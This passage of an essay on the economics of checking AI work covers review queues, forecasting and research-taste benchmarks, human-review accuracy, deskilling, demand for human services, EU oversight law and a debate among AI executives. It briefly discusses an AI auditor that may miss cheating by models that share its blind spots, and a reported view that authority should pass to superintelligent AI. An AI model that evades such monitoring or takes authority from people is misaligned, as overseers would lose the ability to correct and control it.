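Programmers rarely have a complete formal statement of what their software should do, so they write tests for particular cases. A rewrite in a new programming language is the easiest to test, because the old program shows what the new one should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude converted about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take one person 167 working days, so tests must have done most of the checking.

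*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. Paying someone $100 an hour to read the code at 400 lines an hour would cost 25 cents a line, more than the AI cost to write it.

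A new feature has no old version to compare it with, and weak tests let bad code through. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated success rates severalfold on SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of whether AI can fix real bugs. Many projects therefore still have a maintainer who reads each change and decides whether to accept it.

A modest rise in the number of changes can overwhelm a maintainer. Suppose she can review ten a day on average and eight arrive, at irregular times. The standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision is

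1 / (reviews per day − arrivals per day),

which gives half a day. With nine arrivals, it is a full day. In field experiments with 4,867 developers that Margondai and colleagues describe, AI tools raised the number of tasks people completed by 26%. If eight arrivals rise by 26%, they become 10.1, which is more than she can review, and the backlog grows without limit. Yet she is as fast as before, and the developers are only a quarter faster.

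By the same arithmetic, an AI reviewer is very valuable. If it rejects a third of the changes before she sees them, she gets 6.7 a day and the wait falls to about seven hours. This works as long as she would have rejected those changes anyway. If the AI reviewer rejects changes she would have accepted, her queue is shorter but the program is worse.

Developers may also misjudge how much time checking takes. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools on projects they knew well, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

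### Judging before the outcome is known

Doctors, investors and research managers often have to judge a plan long before anyone can test it. Forecasting contests measure this skill, because events eventually settle each question. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

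Good forecasts can make checking cheaper when the outcome won't be known for a long time. A company that wants to know whether a court will enforce its unusual contract clauses could get a probability for each one now and send only the doubtful ones to a lawyer. But Wilson's result is about averages over many questions, and a forecaster who is right on average can still misjudge a clause that could ruin the company.

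When an AI and a human disagree on a well-defined calculation, the human may be the one who is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Graders at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions they were using contained errors.

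Models do much worse at choosing between research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers discuss pairs of AI safety research proposals and say which they preferred. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were strong. They estimate that a human expert would agree with the researchers' final choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

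With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the rerun doesn't show that models have become worse. But it also shows no sign of the rapid progress seen in forecasting. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web access. Both might do better with more effort.

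Other tests without quick feedback gave similar results. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, using the reviewers' scores as the standard. The models were consistently too optimistic, and if a checker approves nearly everything, people still have to do the checking themselves. Many models also still favour an option because of its position, so *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Random guessing therefore scores 25%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same field went on to publish. The models often found the directions that researchers took, but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

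The findings differ when models can see results as they go. In Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), *TasteVal*, a model designs an experiment in AI research, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one. The score is how much computing the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. Among leading models, that ratio has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

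The tests differ in their standard of success as well as in feedback. TasteVal scores a model by what works, while TASTE scores it by what experts prefer. If the experts are poor judges of proposals, a model that often disagrees with them might be no worse a judge than they are. Finding out would require carrying out both projects in each of the 92 pairs. At three months per project, that would take 46 years of a researcher's time, or much less if AI agents did the work. In fields where experiments are cheap, trying several proposals may become a better way to choose than asking anyone's opinion.

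### When a human check makes things worse

Adding a person to check a machine can make the results worse, though companies often do it on the assumption that it can't hurt. The main evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the review of 106 experiments mentioned in the first section. Margondai and colleagues report that people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Those AI systems were mostly old and simple, so the numbers are out of date, but the reason for the loss still applies.

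Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 diagnoses right. A doctor reviews them all, corrects two of the five wrong ones, and mistakenly changes three of the right ones. Accuracy falls to 94%. The table shows the results for other systems if her rates of correct and mistaken changes stay the same.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 95% | 94% |
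| 99% | 96% |

She is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly overrule. To keep adding value, she has to overrule it less often, which she can do only if she knows how good it is.

People also make the opposite mistake and follow AI when it is wrong. In an experiment with mammograms, radiologists were right about 80% of the time until they saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy then fell to between 20% and 45%, depending on experience. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI tool read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. If checkers accept an AI's mistakes and overrule its correct answers, the results are worse than with no checking.

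These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and there is less newer evidence. The physics problems are a small recent example, in which graders who trusted the human solutions would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones. Checking a strong system can still help when the person knows something the system doesn't. A lawyer may know that her client plans to sell the company next year, which isn't in any document the model has seen, and this will improve her decisions however good the model is at law. But a person who has the same information as the model and less skill has little to add.

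### Checking a sample

If people check only some of the work, somebody needs to know how well they check it. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose a company hides 20 faulty clauses in 1,000 contracts, and a lawyer finds 12 of them, or 60%, along with six real faults. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, she also found about 60% of those, so there were about ten and she missed about four. If the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, this method will overestimate the share of real faults she found.

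AI can help determine which contracts the lawyer reads. If an AI checker flags 500 contracts out of 10,000, she can read those plus 300 drawn at random from the rest. At an hour each, that takes 800 hours instead of 10,000. If none of the 300 is faulty, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged contracts are. That still allows for as many as 95 faulty contracts, which might be tolerable for routine office supply orders but not for aircraft leases.

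Jaffe and Sherburn used half of this method to catch cheating in their experiments. An AI auditor checked every run, and people reviewed only the cases it flagged. The human review protects models from false accusations, but it can't reveal cheating the auditor missed. The auditor was built on Opus 5.5, which was also the best-performing model in the test, and it flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or the other leading models. Either those models didn't cheat, or the auditor missed it because it has the same blind spots they do.

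### Computing, hours and waiting

Where a program can recognise a right answer, as with a formal proof, a rewritten program or a proposed counterexample, companies can buy more checking by buying more computers. The human hours that remain come from three sources:

hours = new specifications × time to read each + outputs × share flagged × time per flag + random audits.

The share of cases flagged for human review determines whether human work grows as fast as output. If output grows a hundredfold and the share stays at 5%, flagged cases take a hundred times as many hours of human work. If the share falls to 0.1%, they take only twice as many. For contracts and ordinary code, the share depends on how reliable the models are and how well AI checkers identify the cases they are likely to get wrong. In mathematics, the share is already close to zero for proofs in Lean, and most of the remaining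 work is in the specifications.

Each choice between research proposals still takes experts hours, at least when trying both would take a lot of time or money. The number of choices could grow quickly if AI makes proposals almost effortless to produce. A funder who receives a thousand good applications instead of ten has a hundred times as much to read. She could let a model discard most of them, but present evidence suggests it would discard many of the ones she wanted.

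Some work can't be checked faster, even with more computers or people. If a cancer treatment is meant to keep patients alive for five years, it takes five years to see whether it does. Doctors can look for earlier signs, such as a shrinking tumour, and a model may learn to predict survival from them, but testing those predictions still means waiting to see how long the first patients live.

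## Whether the supply of human judgment can grow

Even with automatic checks, people still have to read new specifications, handle flagged cases and audit samples. This work need not limit growth if people can do more of it every year. How much judgment they can supply depends on how many people do this work, how many hours each spends on it, and how much they get done per hour, which depends on their skill and tools.

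The table gives rough estimates of how fast each part can change.

| Part of the supply | Time for a large change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Weeks if they already have the skill, decades if the population has to grow | The size of the workforce |
| Hours per person | Weeks | The length of the working day |
| Skill | Weeks for simple grading, up to ten years for a specialist | Practice, and experts to learn from |
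| Tools | Months | How far people can rely on them |

### If displaced workers became judges

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, though given the sample size the true figure is probably between 2% and 4%. Three percent of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States is 4.8 million people. If they all spent 1,800 hours a year judging AI work, they would supply 8.6 billion hours a year, about 900 times as many as Mercor's contractors were working in early 2026. This is an upper estimate, because many of them will have found other jobs.

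The supply of human judgment would be much larger if machines took over most ordinary work. Suppose that 5% of the roughly 290 billion hours Americans work each year now go to judgment, and that machines free half of the total. If everyone they replaced moved into judging, the hours of judgment would rise elevenfold. That would be enough for about 80 years if the amount of work to check grew 3% a year, but for only three and a half years if it doubled every year. After that, few people would be left to move into judging.

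Most of these hours would also be of little use for checking contracts. Suppose a lawyer finds 80% of the serious faults in a contract, and a reader with no legal training finds 10%. Ten untrained readers may do little better than one, because they all lack the same knowledge and so will mostly miss the same faults. If their mistakes were independent, they would together find 65%. For questions of taste, asking more people gives a better answer, and they don't need a degree.

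The best new checkers are people who used to do the work themselves, such as lawyers who no longer draft contracts. The supply of skilled checkers is therefore easy to expand while people who learned by doing the work are still in the workforce. It's less clear who will replace them when they retire.

### When nobody starts as a junior

Catalini and colleagues call this problem the Missing Junior Loop. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and if machines do the routine work, fewer people become experts. In the simplest version of their model,

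yearly change in experience = practice − d × experience,

where d is the fraction of experience that disappears each year as people forget or retire. Experience stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

experience = practice / d.

Suppose the juniors at a law firm get 10,000 hours of practice a year from drafting, and d is 10%. The firm's experience settles at 100,000 hours. If machines then take over 80% of the drafting, the juniors get 2,000 hours of practice a year, and the firm's experience falls slowly towards 20,000 hours. In this model, the cost of verifying a piece of work is inversely proportional to experience, so the legal brief that cost $1,500 to verify in the earlier example gets steadily more expensive to verify.

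| Years after the change | Experience, in hours | Cost to verify a brief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $1,500 |
| 5 | 69,000 | $2,200 |
| 10 | 49,000 | $3,000 |
| 20 | 31,000 | $4,900 |
| Eventually | 20,000 | $7,500 |

With the $5,000 budget from that example, the firm would stop checking briefs after about 21 years. By then it would be hard to start checking again, because new experts take years to train.

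A fuller version of the model includes education, which complements practice. If the two have equal weight, cutting practice by 80% reduces the flow of new experience by only 55%. Doubling the time spent on education would then raise the flow from 45% to 63% of its original level, so more law school would help but could not easily make up for the missing work.

The equation is probably too pessimistic because it omits what people learn by checking. If the juniors spent their 8,000 free hours checking the machine's drafts, and learned half as much from an hour of checking as from an hour of drafting, experience would settle at 60,000 hours and the brief would cost $2,500.

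The model also equates total experience with the skill of each checker. But a firm could hire a fifth as many juniors and train each as thoroughly as before. It would then have fewer checkers, but they would be as skilled as the old ones, and each check would cost no more. A shortage would appear only if the firm had more work than those checkers could handle.

### Practising on simulated cases

Catalini and colleagues propose replacing the lost work with simulated practice. The amount needed each year is

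simulated practice = d × target experience − practice from real work.

The firm would need 8,000 hours of simulation a year to maintain all 100,000 hours of experience, but only 1,000 to maintain the 30,000 hours needed to keep the brief within budget. Both simulation requirements double if an hour in the simulator teaches half as much as an hour of real work.

In some ways a simulation can teach better than real work. A junior lawyer could review old contracts that later ended in court and find out within minutes which faults she had missed, instead of waiting years. Money is the more likely obstacle. A client pays for drafting, and the junior learns by doing it, but no client pays for her to review old contracts. A firm that pays for this training may also lose her to a competitor as soon as she is useful.

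Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can bring people up to the frontier of what is already known but not beyond it, because a machine could learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. That seems right for perfect simulations, but most checking doesn't require going beyond the frontier, and an imperfect simulator can still teach a person a lot.

### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

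If automation is already cutting off the supply of future experts, hiring of young people should have fallen most in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tested this with payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no similar gap among older workers.

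The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks and in those that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster where work depends more on knowledge from practice. These findings fit the theory of the missing juniors well.

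Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves a difference of 8 points, small enough that it could be due to chance. Controlling for education may remove part of a real effect, since AI is good at much of what universities teach. But employment in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

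Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Others blamed overhiring by technology companies. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper from May 2026, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy. It also finds that hiring of young workers fell abruptly when ChatGPT came out. That timing casts doubt on the theory that AI caused the decline, because few companies could have automated much junior work within weeks.

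Remote work may matter too. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming argues that people who work from home are harder to train, and that a company hiring remotely can choose among experienced people from the whole country. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was possible. The lack of a significant rise doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer may now work in a shop, where she isn't learning to check code.

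The best evidence against AI as the cause of the decline in early-career employment comes from comparing companies that use it with companies that don't. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found effects on earnings and recorded hours that were indistinguishable from zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. In the United States, OPB cites a study of more than 21,000 firms in which entry-level headcount grew by 12% at the firms that spent the most on AI, though those firms may have been growing anyway.

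The Danish data end in December 2024, before companies began to hand whole projects to AI agents. They also measure hours worked, not how much practice workers get. A junior accountant may work the same hours as before but let a chatbot do the tasks she would have learned from.

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap and it never closed, the loss of experience would be modest. If practice falls by 19% and d is 10%, experience is 12% lower after ten years and eventually 19% lower. Each check would then cost 23% more, and tools that raised output per hour of judgment by 2% a year would offset that in about eleven years. The loss would be larger if hiring keeps falling, or if the juniors who are hired learn less than their predecessors did.

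### Do experts lose their skill?

People who are already experts may also get worse if machines do part of their work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

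Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several weaknesses in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. It compared two periods, the patients in them differed, and it didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is surprising if they had become less skilled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months.

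The doctors may have changed their habits instead. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool does a task reliably, people practise it less and turn their attention elsewhere. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues say their study offers hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

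A later Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss of skill look less likely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used a similar system. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
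|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The inexperienced doctors found more with the system but didn't clearly learn from it. Some performed too few procedures at the end to reveal a small change in either direction. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while treating others without it, whereas the Norwegian hospitals had removed it.

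An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that school pupils who used calculators got better at mathematics. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their ability to fly by hand, but they get worse at noticing failures, diagnosing them and deciding what to do. This is worrying because supervising AI involves much the same tasks.

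### Experts who train their replacements

So far the danger has been a shortage of experts, but experts also reduce the need for their own work. When a lawyer corrects a machine's draft, her correction can become training data, and a later model may not make the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. In their model,

growth in knowledge = research + β × hours of expert judgment,

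where β is the rate at which computers capture what experts do. More knowledge makes automation cheaper, so every hour of checking brings forward the day when a machine can do the work. Refusing to take part would not help an individual lawyer much, because the company can pay another one with similar knowledge.

Suppose a company's model drafts 10,000 contracts a year, and 5% of them contain a problem that only the company's lawyer can solve, so she handles 500 cases. If her corrections cut that share to 3%, she will have 300 cases next year if the number of contracts stays the same, and 600 if it doubles. Her workload grows only if the number of contracts rises by more than two-thirds. In practice, her corrections would help less if the model received her edits but not her reasons. She may have deleted a clause only because one client dislikes it, and a model that learned to delete it everywhere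 would create new work for her.

Catalini and colleagues describe both the lost juniors and the recorded corrections as eroding human oversight, but the two have opposite economic effects. Losing juniors can create a shortage of experts, which raises their pay and can slow growth, while recording corrections can reduce the need for experts, which lowers their pay and removes the constraint. In the law firm example, experience halves in ten years. If the need for expert checking fell by 7% a year, it would also halve, and there would be no shortage. If the need grew by 7% a year, it would double, and the firm would have a quarter of the experience it required.

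Pay and employment should show which force is stronger, and at present neither points to a shortage. Pay for comparable grading work has fallen, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay in exposed occupations. But a shortage caused by a lack of junior workers would take ten years or more to appear, so current pay can't rule it out.

The worst outcome would combine the two. Machines might learn everything except the rare and dangerous cases. Companies would then need experts only a few days a year, but would need them badly. Those experts would get little practice, and few young people would choose a career that consisted mostly of waiting. Companies could solve this problem by paying experts to be ready, as hospitals and airlines already do for emergencies, but they would have to pay for far more hours than they used.

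### Getting more from each hour

Better tools are the most promising way to expand the supply, because they don't depend on finding more people. They can summarise an AI agent's work, sort cases so that experts see only the doubtful ones, or monitor an agent as it works and stop it when something looks wrong. Few good measurements of the gains exist, and some of the best come from medicine.

Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI assistance and 36.7% without it, a relative improvement of 22%. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, reports rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it, with a clear gain among experts. But the experienced doctors in Norway did not improve, and Zhou's hospital at Stanford found no benefit in a three-month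 test and stopped using its system. Pedersen and colleagues note that examinations took slightly longer with AI, so the gain per hour is smaller than the gain per patient.

These tools improve each examination, but a doctor still has to perform every one. Raising the number of cases per hour usually means looking at each case less closely. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to read a contract in full and finds 80% of its faults. With a machine's summary, she needs six minutes and finds 40%. She now finds five times as many faults per hour, which is useful if most contracts would otherwise go unread, but the summary saves her no time if every contract has to meet the old standard.

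General-purpose chatbots also free some time. At Danish workplaces that encouraged their use and provided the software and training, 19% of workers told Humlum and Vestergaard that they saved more than an hour a day. Most chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, but up to 17% said that chatbots had also given them new tasks, including checking AI output.

The effect on long-run growth depends on whether such gains continue. A tool that makes checkers 22% more productive raises their productivity by the same amount as five years of growth at 4% a year. Sustaining that rate would require another 22% gain every five years.

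## Judgment that people keep by choice or by law

More checkers and better tools can relieve a shortage of judgment when the aim is to get the right answer. They don't help if people want a human to decide even when a machine would decide equally well.

### A judge that never does worse

Even if a machine judge's rulings matched the best human judge's in every case, a defendant might still insist on a human. She may think that only a fellow citizen has the right to punish her, or she may want a judge who can be shamed or removed from office. A better machine would not change her mind, because her objection is not about mistakes.

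Real defendants have no guarantee that a machine will judge their case as well as the best human judge would. Much of the present resistance to machine judges probably comes from doubt about their quality, which a long record of good rulings could overcome. This section covers only the resistance that would remain if machines were certain to match the best human judges.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, argues that employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, so a robot that plays every note exactly as they would supplies a different product. Trammell calls goods that require human labor in this way human-intrinsic. A ruling may be human-intrinsic for a defendant who faces prison, but probably not for two companies that want an invoice dispute settled quickly.

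### What buyers pay for a human maker

Most people say they value human work when researchers ask them. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. Experiments with real money provide weaker evidence of this preference.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports on a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI working alone designed others. Buyers then paid to play a redesigned game for about a minute instead of a plain one. In the first of three studies, they offered an average of 37 cents for the games people designed and 47 cents for the AI's. Professional designers also did worse than the AI, though it had only one attempt and couldn't test its games.

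The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game, which should have shrunk the AI's lead if buyers cared about having a human maker. The lead was 6.0 cents among buyers who were told and 6.8 cents among those who weren't, a difference well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

Results for other products are mixed, and people's opinions of AI work are evidently a poor guide to what they will pay for it. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones, but were less willing to pay for them once they knew their origin. The effect came mainly from people listening to pop. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, by Abel and Johnson, 654 people rated a short story lower if its label named an AI as the author, yet they offered as much money to finish reading it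 as people who thought a person had written it.

A human maker may matter more when the product is unique. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but an AI-made print by only 21%. Imas thinks buyers regard anything an AI makes as something it could make again.

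None of these experiments tested decisions about the buyer's own life, like those a judge or doctor makes. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and messages than health tasks. In their written answers, many wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept the final say. But nobody had to pay for that final say. People who had already used AI for a task also tended to want more of it automated, so some of the demand for human control may fade as people get used to AI.

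### Spending more without producing less

Suppose, though, that people do want human services and keep wanting them. Trammell shows with a simple formula that these services could absorb nearly all spending. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. A person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so the formula does not favour human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, and the price falls accordingly. If L stays at 1, spending divides as follows:

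| Machine-made goods per person, K | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Machine production has grown tenfold, and the fixed supply of human services did not slow it, because factories do not need singers to run. This complicates the test from the second section, in which a rising cost share is a sign that judgment is a binding constraint. Here the share rises from 9% to 99% without limiting the production of anything else, so the test works only for judgment that goes into making other things.

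Measured growth would still slow. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so once human services account for 99% of spending, doubling the output of every factory adds only about 1% to GDP. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease, but people would pay for human services such as singing because they already had nearly all the machine-made goods they wanted.

Trammell doubts that spending will shift towards work that people prefer humans to do. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Time also limits this kind of spending, because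 people at a concert can't spend that evening on whatever machines have learned to offer.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong example. His "relational sector" includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, and he estimates that it employs nearly 50 million Americans. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. He also points out that richer households spend relatively more on services like these. Trammell answers that we can't infer from the habits of today's rich what people will buy once new products exist, which seems right. When the two debated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Imas admitted that the data to settle the matter don't exist. To get them, somebody would have to measure, job by job, how much more people would pay to keep a human in it. A doctor might count as relational if patients would pay for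 her to deliver a diagnosis, even if machines did all her other work.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) examine a scenario in which human work does not stay scarce, as machines replace labour and drive down wages until labour is economically redundant. If that happened everywhere except in the relational sector, displaced workers would look for jobs there, and pay might fall even as spending rose.

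### What European law requires of a person

Laws can keep people in a process even if no buyer would pay to have them there. In the European Union, the main examples are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, which provide for human review in different ways.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. A company can automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can explain their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A bank therefore doesn't need an employee to review every application, but it needs enough employees to handle objections. It can't easily avoid the rule by adding a token human step. In 2023 the EU's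 Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as a decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

The AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can monitor, override and stop them (Article 14). Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it (Article 26). Those people don't generally have to approve each output, but for remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exemptions from this rule for some police and border work.

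The number of staff a bank needs for human review depends heavily on the type of duty it has. Suppose, for a hypothetical bank, that reviewing a loan decision takes ten minutes, 2% of applicants contest their decisions, each contested case takes half an hour, and a team of five can oversee the whole system. The table gives the number of full-time staff each duty would require.

| Duty | 1 million applications a year | 10 million applications a year |
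|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 93 | 930 |
| Review contested decisions | 6 | 56 |
| Oversee the system | 5 | 5 |

A right to contest decisions requires much less human work than a review of every decision, but that work still grows in step with output unless the share of unhappy applicants falls. The last row depends on the assumption that five people can still notice when the system goes wrong. They could stop a pattern of bad refusals but would probably miss a single unfair one.

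The AI Act's preamble says that a human must make the final decision in court. A preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. The Act's binding rules classify software that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, so people have to oversee it.

Most of these duties under the AI Act don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Jordan Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment didn't change the duty of human oversight. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package in November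 2025, according to Agent Liability EU.

### Which decisions to hand over

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should keep deciding. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge of many other things even if they made worse decisions.

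Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but a spokesperson for the company replied that its CEO, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to give AI more freedom to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*). He accused rival executives of dealing in slogans,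 and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei didn't address his previous remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

These executives disagree less than their quarrel suggests, since none of them defended government by AI. The hard cases are the ones that don't fall clearly on either side of Amodei's distinction. When a bank's software refuses a loan, it performs a task, but a million refusals amount to a policy on who gets to buy a house. People could keep control of that policy by setting the software's rules and letting it decide individual loans. That arrangement is harder to accept in criminal sentencing, because the defendant wants a person to consider her case as well as the rules.

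### Control at the price of speed

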